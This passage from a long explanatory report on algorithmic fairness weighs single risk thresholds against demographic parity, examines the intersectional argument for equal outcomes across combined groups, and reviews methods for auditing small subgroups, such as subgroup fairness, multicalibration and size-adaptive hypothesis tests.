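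Their courtroom example uses records from Broward County, Florida, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They suppose that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime, which implies a threshold of 25%. Parity would then mean detaining white defendants at a risk of 16% and Black defendants only at 31%. (The 2018 text gives these two figures for the opposite groups, but that would widen the gap, and it discusses white defendants as facing the stricter rule.) White defendants would lose their liberty on weaker grounds, and Black communities might suffer more crime, since most victims of violence know their attacker.

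Parity can also take resources away from the group it is meant to help. Corbett-Davies and Goel examined a hospital programme with room for about 1,000 of roughly 50,000 patients. Choosing the patients most likely to have high medical costs enrolled 205 Black patients. Requiring equal error rates among high-cost patients cut this to 113, and parity had the same effect, because Black patients were more likely to have high costs. Among women aged 25 to 34, parity would instead have enrolled more Black patients than choosing by risk alone. Whether parity helps or harms a group therefore depends on which group has the higher measured risk and on whether the decision helps or harms the people it selects.

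### Hardt's objection

In 2016 the computer scientist Moritz Hardt argued that parity is too weak, because a company can satisfy it by choosing carefully among one group and almost at random among another. This can happen without malice if the company has less data on a minority. He also thought it was too strong, because it rules out even a perfect prediction whenever the groups' real outcomes differ. Foulds and Pan quote him as saying that any paper adopting parity as a general measure of fairness is "fundamentally flawed", though he accepted that it is reasonable in some applications.

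Foulds and Pan reply that predicting an outcome and making a decision are different tasks. A college might predict applicants' grades accurately, but poverty, discrimination and bullying affect those grades, so admitting students in order of predicted grades may not be fair. Likewise, knowing exactly who will repay a loan does not determine who ought to get one. This answers Hardt's point about perfect prediction well, but not his point about careless selection. A bank that picked its group B borrowers at random could report perfect parity while leaving many of them in default.

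Corbett-Davies and Goel also insist on separating prediction from decision, but draw a different lesson. They want the risk score to be as accurate as possible, so that policymakers can see the trade-offs and argue about the threshold. If engineers adjust the score until the groups' rates match, nobody can easily tell how much extra risk the institution has accepted or who bears it. That is a strong reason not to adjust the scores, but it does not show that the threshold should be the same for everyone.

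### When the argument fails

The argument for one threshold holds only if the recorded outcome is the one that matters. Courts, for example, care about crime but have data on arrests. Banks can observe default more easily than courts can observe crime.

It also requires adequate information about each person. The 2023 version describes a diabetes model trained on poor measurements of Asian patients' age and weight. The errors push the estimates towards the group's average, so that 97% of Asian patients exceed the 1.5% threshold instead of 81%. The scores are still calibrated and every patient faces the same threshold, but many Asian patients get tests they do not need.

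Accurate risk estimates sometimes require using the protected attribute itself. COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending, ignores sex. In Broward County, women with a score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, so a court that applied one cut-off to the score would treat women more strictly than men with the same risk. Similarly, in a diabetes model that ignores race, a 1.5% threshold corresponds to a real risk of about 1% for white patients and 3% for Asian patients. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that using separate scores for each group may reduce trust in the courts or encourage false ideas about inherent racial differences. Discrimination law also restricts the use of such scores.

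The most important condition is that the stakes are comparable. Detaining a single parent may do more harm than detaining someone without children, and Corbett-Davies and Goel say a policymaker might reasonably set different thresholds for the two. They mention a similar argument about race, that detaining Black defendants may harm society more than detaining white defendants. They also cite a theoretical model in which group-specific hiring thresholds encourage under-represented workers to invest in training, until the separate thresholds are no longer needed.

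College admissions violate the condition in another way, because places are limited and a college may value diversity as well as academic preparation. The 2023 version proves that every efficient policy then uses a threshold within each group, but the thresholds may differ between groups, and a policy that satisfies parity can sometimes be efficient. This is a large concession, and the remaining objection is that there is no particular reason to choose parity over the other efficient policies.

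In the lending example, suppose a government wants to rebuild wealth in group B and values each loan there at $800 more than the bank does. The expected value of such a loan becomes 1,800 − 5,000r, and the threshold for group B rises to 36%. The bank should now approve everyone in group B, compared with 80% of group A. If the extra value were $700, the threshold would be 34% and the bank should still approve only half of group B. With a smoother spread of risks, some value between $700 and $800 would produce exactly equal approval rates, but the government would need a reason to choose it. An advocate of parity could answer that equality between groups is valuable in itself, and Foulds and Pan say that many people hold this view.

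### Comparing people at equal risk

If fairness means treating equally risky people alike, an investigator should compare decisions at each level of risk. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes risk-adjusted regression, a way to do this when records are detailed enough. The investigator first estimates each person's risk from everything on record, including race, and then compares how often decision-makers act against members of each group who have the same estimated risk. Finally, the investigator calculates how much an unrecorded factor could change the result.

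Comparing people at the same risk avoids the problem of infra-marginality. It also avoids the problem, mentioned earlier, of controls that hide discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 US Supreme Court case, an employer required a high-school diploma for promotion, although the diploma had little to do with doing the job well. Adjusting for risk gives a diploma weight only to the extent that it predicts the outcome.

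Jung and colleagues applied the method to 2.2 million pedestrian stops in New York between 2008 and 2011. Police frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so Black and Hispanic people had about 1.7 times the odds of a frisk that white people had. Controlling for everything the officers recorded reduced this ratio to about 1.2, whereas controlling for the risk of carrying a weapon raised it to about 2. The officers' records included reasons such as "furtive movements", which correlated with race but predicted weapons poorly. The disparity persisted when the researchers compared stops in similar locations, and when they allowed for a hidden factor that tripled the odds of being frisked and the odds of having a weapon found.

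Under the single-threshold view, a policy can therefore be unfair even if it never mentions race. When the researchers simulated frisk decisions that ignored race, the odds of being frisked were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people at the same risk. In the real data, police frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. The researchers suggest that if police based frisks more strictly on risk, they would frisk many fewer people, especially minorities, without missing more weapons.

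The measure does not always show which group fared worse. Police frisked Hispanic people more often than Black people at low levels of risk, but less often at high levels. The answer then depends on how an analyst averages over risk, and Jung and colleagues knew of no legal rule for choosing a method.

### Does the argument assume that society is fair?

Foulds and colleagues say that the infra-marginality principle treats society as a level playing field. Corbett-Davies and Goel deny that society is one. They write that group differences in reoffending "are themselves a product of past social and economic discrimination", but that estimates of a person's present risk can still be accurate. Their argument would still apply in a deeply unjust society if its conditions held.

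The argument for a single threshold needs a premise about what a decision-maker owes people. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter in a textbook by Solon Barocas, Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, sets out three views of equality of opportunity. On the narrow view, decision-makers should treat people alike if they are alike now. On the broad view, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, society should let people of similar ability and ambition achieve similar success, whatever happens in any single decision. On the intermediate view, decision-makers should sometimes disregard differences that past injustice or misfortune produced. A single threshold fits the narrow view and conflicts with the intermediate one. It is compatible with the broad view if schools, taxes and other institutions make up for disadvantage.

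A weakness of the narrow view is that it would let an employer rank applicants by their willingness to accept low pay and treat equally desperate people equally. That would be consistent, but few would call it fair. Corbett-Davies and Goel avoid this problem because they value consistency only as a means to good outcomes, so a threshold on the wrong quantity would not satisfy them.

Supporters of the intermediate view argue, as the intersectional critic did against the bank, that a decision can compound an earlier injustice. According to the chapter, this objection has nothing to do with accuracy, and it may oblige decision-makers to discount some facts even if their predictions get worse. A defender of the single threshold can reply that ignoring a risk does not remove it. If discrimination had raised a group's rate of diabetes, doctors who ignored the extra risk would leave more of its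 members untreated. Likewise, a borrower who defaults on an unaffordable loan may end up poorer than before.

This reply works best where the person being judged is also the one harmed by a mistake. It is weaker for pretrial detention, where a defendant loses his liberty for the safety of others and his risk may partly reflect wrongs done to him. The assumption of equal stakes is also harder to defend in an unjust society. If past exclusion has left group B with little wealth, a loan may do more good for its members than for those of group A, and the formula would then give group B a higher risk threshold.

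## How does intersectionality lead to equal outcomes across combined groups?

The argument for a single threshold is based on people's risks at the time of the decision. Foulds and colleagues start with the social conditions that produced those risks, and conclude that a fair system would usually give similar outcomes to people in every combination of groups. They made this argument in 2018, published a shorter version in 2020 and restated it in 2023 with few changes. The argument combines claims about society with a claim about what people deserve, so it is easier to test one step at a time.

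### The argument in steps

1. Systems of oppression such as racism and sexism interlock, so the disadvantage people face depends on the combination of groups they belong to.
2. This disadvantage lowers people's measured merit, or raises their measured risk, so that it understates their potential. Potential here means what they could have achieved without the disadvantage.
3. Potential does not differ substantially between groups or combinations of groups.
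4. A fair allocation would give people the outcomes their potential would have earned.
5. A fair allocation would therefore give every combination of groups roughly equal outcomes.

Step 4 is a moral claim, and the argument fails without it. Foulds and colleagues mostly state it as an aim. Foulds and Pan defend it more fully, using an image from President Lyndon Johnson's 1965 speech at Howard University. Two people run a hundred-yard dash, one of them with shackled legs. When the shackled runner has gone 10 yards and the other 50, the judges decide the race is unfair. If they only remove the shackles, he will still be 40 yards behind. It would be fairer to let him make up the gap or to restart the race.

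The image works well for contests. A race is supposed to reward the faster runner, so shackles that hide who is faster defeat its purpose. Many decisions have other purposes too. A bank needs its loans repaid, and a hospital has to treat people who are ill now, whatever made them ill. Foulds and Pan also report that critics of affirmative action ask about runners who are 10 or 20 yards behind for other reasons, such as the children of white working-class families. An intersectional approach can address this objection by counting social class among the attributes, but a fairness rule that covers only race and sex would not help those runners.

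### Two pictures of society

Foulds and colleagues compare the two views using causal diagrams, in which an arrow from one factor to another means the first influences the second. They draw two diagrams for each view, one of society as it is and one of an ideal world.

On the infra-marginality view, people's groups are linked to characteristics, such as income or test scores, that determine their merit or risk and so affect their outcomes. In the ideal world, decisions depend on merit alone. Group membership can still affect merit, so outcomes may differ between groups.

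The intersectional diagram of society adds systems of oppression and people's potential. Oppression gives people in each combination of groups an advantage or a disadvantage, which can affect everything later in the diagram, including whether their merit matches their potential. In the ideal world, there is no oppression and outcomes depend only on potential. Foulds and Pan note that this implies parity, because in that world's diagram no path of arrows leads from a person's groups to the outcome.

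The ideal diagram leads to equal outcomes only because it has no arrow from groups to potential. Leaving out that arrow assumes that groups have equal potential, so the diagram cannot count as evidence for that assumption. The infra-marginality diagram also oversimplifies the views of some of the people it is meant to describe. Corbett-Davies and Goel, for instance, attribute group differences in reoffending to past discrimination, which the diagram leaves out. Foulds and colleagues do warn that the diagrams summarise broad strands of research and that individual works may differ.

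### From equal potential to equal rates

In the ideal world, the rate of good outcomes follows the same formula as a group's approval rate under the bank's single-threshold rule, with a person's potential u in place of the risk r. The rate for combination s is the sum of d(u) × f(u | s), where f(u | s) is the share of people in that combination who have potential u. If f(u | s) is the same for every combination, the rates are equal.

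On this reading, the intersectional view also applies one cut-off to everyone but disagrees with the infra-marginality principle about what to measure. Foulds and Pan accept something close to this, writing that correcting the disparities makes a system more meritocratic if they are unfair and less so if they are not.

In a hiring example from Foulds and colleagues, an employer hires everyone who scores at least 10.5 on a test. Scores in each of two groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, but the average is 10 in the first group and 12 in the second, so the employer hires 31% of the first group and 93% of the second. Foulds and colleagues call this "clearly unsatisfactory", a judgment that depends on their assumption that the two groups are about equally capable of doing the job. If disadvantage had lowered every score in the first group by two points, adding those points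 back would let the employer keep the same cut-off and hire 93% of both groups.

If the test instead measured ability correctly, the same step would lower one group's pass mark from 10.5 to 8.5 for no job-related reason. We cannot tell from the scores alone whether the test measures ability correctly.

Even groups with the same average potential can have unequal outcomes. If two groups both average 12, but the standard deviation is 1 in the first and 2 in the second, an employer who wanted only people above 14 would hire about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. This would happen even with no oppression and a perfect measure of potential, so the problem of infra-marginality also arises in the ideal world. The argument needs the groups to have similar shares of people above the cut-off, which is a stronger assumption than similar averages, especially for very selective jobs and colleges.

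Adding two points to every score also assumes that everyone in the group lost the same amount. Rahman and colleagues use this kind of correction in one of their measures. They shift one group's scores by a constant so that the two groups' averages match, then compare people with similar adjusted scores, and they describe this as a form of affirmative action. But disadvantage varies within a group. If a college lowers its cut-off for a group, the students it newly admits are those who were just below the old cut-off, and they may well be the members of the group who suffered least. Those whom poverty or discrimination harmed most may still be far below the new one. Protecting finer combinations of groups reduces this problem because their members have more in common, but some variation will remain in any group.

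Equal rates can also hide the careless selection that Hardt objected to. In *approaching fairness* (2016), he imagines a luxury hotel chain that shows a promotion to wealthy white people, who are likely to visit, and to less affluent Black people, who are not. The chain achieves parity if it shows the promotion to the same share of each group, but hardly any of the Black recipients can use it. This could not happen in the ideal world of the diagrams, where outcomes depend on each person's potential. Parity requires the equal rates of that world but doesn't require outcomes to depend on individual potential, so at best it approximates a just allocation.

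### Predicting grades and admitting students

Foulds and colleagues' main example is a college that trains admissions software on past records to predict applicants' grades. Drawing on *Bandwidth Recovery*, a 2017 book by Cia Verschelden, they list burdens that fall more heavily on students from marginalised groups, including chronic stress, poor access to healthcare and doubts about whether they belong. LGBT students more often face bullying and the strain of concealing who they are. Verschelden argues that these burdens reduce students' "cognitive bandwidth", the attention they have left for studying. Foulds and colleagues also cite a survey of 6,450 transgender and gender non-conforming people to show that the burdens are heavier where groups overlap. In that survey, people of colour, especially Black respondents, reported the most serious discrimination.

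The survey is good evidence that disadvantage depends on combinations of groups, but the argument also needs evidence of how much that disadvantage lowers grades, which the survey does not provide. Verschelden's account makes it plausible that disadvantage lowers grades, but does not establish how much of any particular gap this effect explains.

Foulds and colleagues use the example to distinguish predicting an outcome from making a decision. They conclude that the college need not treat accuracy as its main goal, and add that researchers measure accuracy against records that unfair conditions have already affected. When parity appears to make a system less accurate, some of that loss may occur because the system no longer reproduces the effects of those conditions.

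Foulds and colleagues need the distinction for cases where an applicant's hardship will continue at college. Suppose an applicant's school record is weak because she worked nights, but she would do very well at a college that gave her a grant. The college then needs a more accurate prediction, which would show that she deserves a place, and a defender of the single threshold would agree. Suppose instead that the hardship will keep her grades down at college too. An accurate prediction will then be low, and the college would need some other reason to admit her ahead of someone with better predicted grades.

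Sometimes the records reflect prejudice. Foulds and Pan describe a program that St George's Medical Hospital developed in the late 1970s and early 1980s to screen applicants to its medical school. Its developers adjusted it until its scores correlated more than 90% with the selection panel's, and in imitating the panel it reduced the chance of an interview for women and racial minorities. The panel's choices were a bad measure of who would make a good doctor. Both sides of the dispute can condemn this, because neither wants an institution to copy a biased panel.

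Separating prediction from allocation leaves open which allocation rule to use. A college that stopped ranking applicants by predicted grades could reward progress made in difficult circumstances, reserve places for poor students, or hold a lottery among everyone able to pass the course. It could also aim for parity between groups, but favoring parity over the other rules requires the premise of equal potential.

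### Do groups have equal potential?

Foulds and colleagues introduce this premise with the word "assuming", and in the 2020 version they refer to people's "unbiased potential". Foulds and Pan defend the premise most fully, arguing that race and gender are social constructs and that there is little scientific evidence of legitimate biological differences in ability between racial or gender groups. They add that suggesting such differences without clear evidence can veer into prejudice.

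This is a reasonable starting point for race and gender, but it supports a narrower claim than the argument requires. "Potential" could mean what people were capable of at birth, or what an adult could do now with fair treatment and support. The biological evidence concerns something like potential at birth. Employers and colleges mostly deal with adult potential, which also depends on schooling, health and years of experience that changing an admission rule can't restore. Interests matter too, because two equally able groups may want different careers.

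The premise is harder to accept for other attributes. Foulds and colleagues include disability among the dimensions of oppression, yet some disabilities limit what a person can do in certain jobs even with every reasonable adjustment. Age is another difficult case. In hospitalisation records that Islam and colleagues use, the rate of one outcome differed by a factor of about eight between age groups and by about 5% between genders. Oppression may harm older people's health, but it is unlikely to explain most of a gap that large, since ageing itself makes people ill. Islam and colleagues nevertheless used these records to demonstrate a training method that makes predictions nearly equal across age groups. That is acceptable as a technical test, but a hospital that planned care this way would risk overlooking older patients who needed treatment.

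### When the authors would not use their own definition

Islam and colleagues claim only that their definition suits cases where structural oppression causes the differences in risk. They explain this as meaning that an unfair process has affected the risks. These conditions differ because oppression could affect a group's risk without accounting for the whole difference between that group and another.

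In the hiring example, suppose that disadvantage explains one point of the two-point gap in test scores. Correcting for it would raise the lower group's average to 11 and its hiring rate from 31% to 69%, still below the other group's 93%. The theory of intersectionality, as Foulds and colleagues describe it, implies that unfair processes *often influence* merit and risk. To justify full parity, one also has to show that these processes explain nearly all of the difference in the case at hand.

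Islam and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure, which counts only the disparity that an algorithm adds to what was already in the data. When nobody knows how much of the difference oppression caused, they suggest treating the two measures as informal upper and lower bounds on unfairness. The range between the bounds will be wide wherever the data are very unequal.

Foulds and Pan turn the limit into practical guidelines. If groups differ in ability for legitimate reasons, they call parity "not appropriate" and recommend threshold tests instead. Where strong evidence shows that most of a disparity is unfair, they would allow strict parity even if it reduces accuracy substantially. When accuracy matters, they generally suggest making outcomes as equal as possible while keeping at least 95% of the original system's accuracy. These guidelines are much more moderate than one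 would expect from the ideal-world diagram, and they leave considerable room for the single-threshold view.

Islam and colleagues also advise against simple parity when another factor legitimately explains the gap. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted a larger share of male than female applicants to its graduate programmes, but more than half of its departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. The overall gap arose because women more often applied to selective departments. In such cases, Islam and colleagues propose comparing admission rates within each department.

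But they acknowledge in their caveats that gender discrimination varies widely between fields and strongly influences which subjects women choose. If discrimination steered women away from the less selective departments, comparing rates within departments would conceal one of the ways oppression worked. Two analysts could therefore apply the same theory to the same figures and reach opposite conclusions, depending on whether they treat the choice of department as free or as a product of discrimination.

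### Which groups to protect, and what to equalise

From their argument, Foulds and colleagues derive five criteria for an intersectional definition of fairness:

- It should consider several protected attributes.
- It should protect every combination of their values, such as Black women.
- It should also protect people grouped by a single attribute, such as women.
- It should protect minorities, which discrimination often affects most.
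- It should correct systematic differences between groups, "assumed to be due to structural oppression", and not build them into new decisions.

Only the last of these is about what the groups should receive. The others determine whose treatment to examine and ensure that a small group counts. The steps of the argument divide in the same way. The demand for equal outcomes comes from the claims about potential and fair allocation, which would still lead to equal outcomes between races if oppression acted along lines of race alone. The claim that oppressions interlock extends this demand to combinations such as Black women.

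One can therefore protect intersectional groups without requiring equal outcomes across them. A regulator could check whether a bank uses a stricter risk threshold for Black women than for anyone else, without objecting if a common threshold gives them fewer loans. Multicalibration also protects groups without requiring parity, since it requires only that scores be calibrated within each of a large family of subgroups. Islam and colleagues agree that it considers multiple attributes, but say it does not directly address the last criterion because it concerns how reliable predictions are, not how outcomes are distributed. They accept that such measures can still serve intersectional fairness where wrong predictions cause the harm, as when facial analysis software misidentifies darker-skinned women. The remedy in that case is to make the software work equally well for them.

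Parity can also be a goal without intersectionality. Foulds and Pan describe a career advice system, trained on social media data, that tended to recommend computer science and management to boys, and nursing, homemaking and customer service to girls. They used a parity-based method to reduce the stereotyping. The method required only one attribute, gender, and no theory about how forms of oppression combine. It also did not conflict with the single-threshold view, because the system was not ranking people by merit or risk.

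Researchers have used the word "intersectional" both for work that only compares combined groups and for work that only addresses systemic disadvantage. *Factoring the Matrix of Domination* (2023), a critical review of work on AI fairness, found that many papers citing intersectionality reduce it to fairness between subgroups and ignore the structures that produce inequality. One of the papers it criticises joined ethnicity and marital status into a new variable called "EthnicMarital". Rahman and colleagues call for correcting systemic disadvantage with their "intersectional" measures, but each of their four experiments compares just two groups defined by one attribute, such as men and women.

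Foulds and colleagues would probably object to splitting the theory this way, since they consider an account of oppression part of what intersectionality means, and Crenshaw's work supports that view. But the General Motors case shows why the two parts need separate arguments. Refusing to hire Black women was a double standard, and a supporter of single thresholds could condemn it once they looked at race and gender together. The later layoffs applied one seniority rule to every worker. To call the layoffs unfair, the plaintiffs also had to argue that the company should not let its earlier exclusion of Black women determine who kept a job.

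## Which combinations of attributes should be protected?

Anyone who compares a bank's approval rates or risk thresholds to check for unfairness first has to choose which groups to compare. Checking one attribute at a time can miss serious discrimination, but checking every combination soon produces groups with very few people.

### Fairness gerrymandering

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme example than the bank that approved fewer Black women. Suppose Black men, Black women, white men and white women each make up a quarter of a population. A classifier, here a program that accepts or refuses people, accepts every Black man and every white woman and refuses everyone else. It accepts 50% of men, women, Black people and white people, so it achieves perfect parity on each attribute, even though it accepts either all or none of the people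 in each combination.

Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can happen without bad intent, because a program trained to equalise rates by race and by sex can do so by letting one subgroup's losses offset another's gains. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) summarises later experiments in which common fairness methods often satisfied single-attribute requirements but left substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

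Single-attribute checks are not always this misleading. In *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness*, Molina and Loiseau cite experiments in which the gaps for single attributes and for combinations were sometimes unrelated, sometimes correlated and sometimes equal. But an auditor can't tell which applies to a given system without checking the combinations.

### Subgroup fairness

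Kearns and colleagues propose a measure called subgroup fairness. For every group g in a chosen collection, it requires that

Pr(g) × |Pr(accepted) − Pr(accepted | g)| ≤ γ

The group's share of the population is multiplied by the gap between the overall acceptance rate and the group's own rate, and γ is the largest product that the auditor will tolerate. The bank in the earlier example approved 55% of all applicants and 40% of Black women, who were a quarter of applicants, so the product for Black women is 0.25 × 0.15, or 0.0375. For women as a whole it is 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. An audit with a limit of 0.03 would therefore flag the bank's treatment of Black women but find no violation by sex or race alone. For the gerrymandered classifier, the product is 0.125 for each combination.

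The size weight limits the effect of sampling error. From a few thousand records, an auditor can estimate quite precisely what share of all applicants are both Black women and approved. To get the approval rate for Black women, the auditor must divide by their share of applicants, which magnifies any error if that share is tiny. Multiplying by the group's size cancels the magnification.

Weighting by group size, however, gives small groups little protection. In the General Motors layoffs, Black women were 155 of 8,561 workers, or 1.8%. The company kept about 75% of its workforce but only one of the 155, a gap of 74 percentage points. Multiplying that gap by the group's share of the workforce gives a score of 0.013, the same as for a group that made up half the workforce and had a gap of 2.7 points. *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) objects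 that underrepresented groups are arguably the ones that intersectional fairness should focus on. The General Motors figures suggest that this objection is right, at least when an auditor uses only the weighted score.

Kearns and colleagues also explain why no definition of fairness can protect every conceivable group. If an auditor may define groups after seeing a classifier's results, any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. They therefore limit protection to groups that a fairly simple rule can describe using protected attributes.

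Even then there may be too many groups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues show that finding a badly treated group is closely related to a prediction problem. Suppose a bank accepts half its applicants. If a rule using only race, sex and similar attributes predicts the bank's decisions much better than chance, the bank treats the people picked out by that rule differently from other applicants. Under standard assumptions, no fast method can solve this problem in every case, but ordinary machine-learning methods often do well in practice. Kearns and colleagues used them to train a classifier on a dataset about communities and crime, alternating between reducing its errors and searching for the group with the worst fairness violation. They approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups defined by a weighted sum of 18 protected attributes, including many groups that would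 have no name or shared history.

### Multicalibration

In 2017, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues independently proposed multicalibration, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, as a way to protect many groups without equalising their outcomes. It requires risk scores to be approximately calibrated within every sufficiently large group in a chosen collection, which might include Black women.

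Scores can be calibrated by race and by sex separately without being calibrated for each combination of the two. Suppose a bank gives a default risk score of 22% to 100 people from each of four subgroups, and 16 of the Black women, 16 of the white men, 28 of the white women and 28 of the Black men would default. That is 44 out of 200, or 22%, for women, for men, for Black people and for white people, so the scores are calibrated on each attribute. But a bank with a 20% threshold would refuse these Black women although their real risk is 16%. Supporters of a single threshold have as much reason as anyone to object, because the bank is refusing people whose risk is below its own cut-off.

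The collection can include much finer groups than these. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues worry about a lender that makes little effort to distinguish between members of a disadvantaged community and gives them all the same score. In the report's main lending example, the average risk in group B was 23%. If the bank gave everyone in group B that score, the scores would be calibrated for the group as a whole, but the bank would refuse all 1,000 people, including the 500 whose risk was 5% or 15%. If the bank can identify those 500 people from its data on income and debts, multicalibration requires their scores to reflect their lower risk, and the bank would then approve 50% of group B.

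The predictor would still approve 80% of group A, and multicalibration does not count the difference in approval rates between groups as a fault. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues compare a city where a forecaster correctly predicts an 80% chance of rain each day with one where the chance is 20%. A more serious example is Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A company that predicted equal risk for both populations would misinform people in at least one of them. It should look for differences in risk within each population rather than rely on ancestry alone.

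Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that an existing predictor can be corrected to satisfy multicalibration with almost no loss of accuracy. They also say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. If past discrimination lowered a community's salaries, a multicalibrated score will reflect the effect of those lower salaries on its members' risk. The researchers accept that preferential treatment may be appropriate in such situations.

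An early and influential study of combined groups likewise involved accuracy and not the allocation of loans or jobs. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. They used pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. These were the error rates in 2017:

| Program | All women | All darker-skinned people | Darker-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
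|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10.7% | 12.9% | 20.8% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 21.3% | 16.5% | 34.5% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 20.3% | 22.4% | 34.7% | 0.3% |

The single-attribute figures showed a problem but understated how badly the programs did on darker-skinned women. The pattern also held among the South African members alone, so differences in photo quality between countries did not fully explain it. The programs were wrong about the women in the photographs, so nobody had to settle whether the groups differed in merit or risk.

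### How quickly groups multiply

*Gender Shades* compared four combinations, and even the smallest contained about 270 people. With more attributes, it is much harder to keep every group that large. Five attributes with two values each produce 2⁵, or 32, full combinations, such as young, disabled, Black, Muslim women. An auditor may also want to protect partial combinations, such as Black women of any age or religion. Each attribute then has three settings, its two values and "any", which gives 3⁵ − 1, or 242, groups after leaving out the one that contains everyone.

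Groups defined by only some of the protected attributes matter in practice. Kearns and colleagues cite a journalistic investigation of Facebook's hate speech rules, which protected any group defined by combining protected attributes, including women and Black people as well as Black women.

Molina and Loiseau say that organisations typically face 10 to 20 protected attributes. Ten attributes with two values each give 1,024 full combinations, or 59,048 groups if those defined by only some of the attributes are included. Twenty attributes give more than a million full combinations. People are also spread unevenly among these groups. If five attributes are independent and each has a value shared by a tenth of the population, only one person in 100,000 has all five values.

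### What 20 applicants can show

Suppose a bank approves 60% of its applicants but only 8 of the 20 Black women over 60 who apply, or 40%. The standard error of a rate p among n people is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.4 × 0.6/20), or about 11 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from about 19% to 61%. (This formula is rough for so few people, but a better one gives 22% to 61%.) The figures are consistent with equal treatment, but also with the bank approving these women at about a third of the usual rate. If 2,000 such women applied and the bank approved 800, the interval would be 38% to 42%, leaving little doubt about the gap.

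Testing many groups makes this worse. If a bank treated everyone equally and an auditor tested 242 groups at the usual 5% level, about 12 would look mistreated by chance. A standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, but the margin for the 20 women would then grow from 21 points to about 41.

Himmelreich, Hsu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that verifying fairness in small groups raises moral as well as statistical problems. They set out criteria that a solution should meet, then sketch a proposal based on simple hypothesis tests and judge it against them.

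Any such test involves a moral choice about who should bear the burden of proof. If the auditor presumes that the bank is fair until the data show otherwise, the bank passes, because 60% is inside the interval for the 20 women. This presumption leaves small groups unprotected. If the bank must instead show that it meets the 80% rule, it has to rule out any rate below 48%, and it fails. It would fail even if it had approved 12 of the 20, which is the general rate, because the interval would then start at about 39%. A bank that treated the group equally would need about 65 applicants from it to pass, so presuming unfairness penalises institutions for having few applicants of a certain kind.

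In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) presume fairness and adapt the test to the size of the subgroup. They compare the subgroup's acceptance rate with everyone else's. If both the subgroup and everyone else include at least 30 accepted and 30 refused people, they use a standard large-sample test. Otherwise they use a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all possible rates as equally plausible and updates on the data. They report a disparity only if the resulting 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

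They also calculate when a group is too small for the test to detect a disadvantage. When a system refuses 30% of people overall, at least 6 members of a group of 10 must be refused before the test detects a disadvantage. At an overall refusal rate of 50%, it takes 9. If the system refuses 90% of people, no group smaller than 35 can provide enough evidence, even if every member is refused. The chance that 35 people would all be refused by bad luck is 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, and it is higher for smaller groups. This limit matters because much of the dispute over parity concerns selective jobs and colleges, which often refuse most applicants.

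Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap over 10 percentage points. They randomly split records from COMPAS, the criminal risk tool, into training and test sets 20 times. For one small subgroup, the fixed rule flagged unfairness in about half the splits, while their test consistently found too little evidence of it. In census data on income, their test flagged a large subgroup that the fixed rule missed. They also found that no single cutoff on the size-weighted score of Kearns and colleagues could separate the groups with statistically significant gaps from the rest.

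This test is a clear improvement on fixed cut-offs, but it only checks whether a gap is real. With enough data, it will flag a gap too small to matter. It will also flag the 30-point gap between groups A and B in the lending example, which is real but may have arisen with the same threshold applied to everyone. Because the test examines one subgroup at a time, checking 242 groups can still produce false alarms.

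### Using larger groups to learn about smaller ones

Another way to deal with scarce data is to infer how a system treats a combination of attributes from how it treats each one separately. Molina and Loiseau prove that this inference is exact when the attributes are independent of each other both in the population and among people who receive the same decision. The worst ratio between combined groups is then the product of the worst ratios for the single attributes. At the bank that approved fewer Black women, the ratio was 0.83 for sex and 0.83 for race. Their product is 0.69, close to the true ratio of 0.67 for the combined groups.

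The method fails for the gerrymandered classifier. Both single-attribute ratios are 1, so their product is 1, but the true ratio is zero. Race and sex are independent in the population but not among the people the classifier accepts, because all the Black people it accepts are men.

Molina and Loiseau concede that real data almost never meet both conditions. They therefore add a margin that grows as the attributes become less independent, and guarantee the result for all but a small share δ of randomly drawn comparisons. Reducing δ from 10% to 1% roughly triples the margin. They suggest that an algorithm that discriminates against one person in a thousand could be called fair to an extent, and that a company might compensate that person. Accepting this may be reasonable for a product recommendation, but it again gives up protection for the smallest groups, now explicitly.

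Combining groups is a third option. Wang and colleagues used 2018 census data from California to train several programs, including some designed for intersectional fairness. They labelled Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders as one group, as two, or as more than ten, such as Hmong, Cambodian and Japanese. They then measured how much the programs' accuracy for people with the desired outcome varied between the detailed groups. Training on the most detailed labels did not always give the smallest differences. In data on travel to work, the method of Kearns and colleagues gave the smallest differences when trained with only two groups. This may be because a program with few examples of a group learns accidental patterns.

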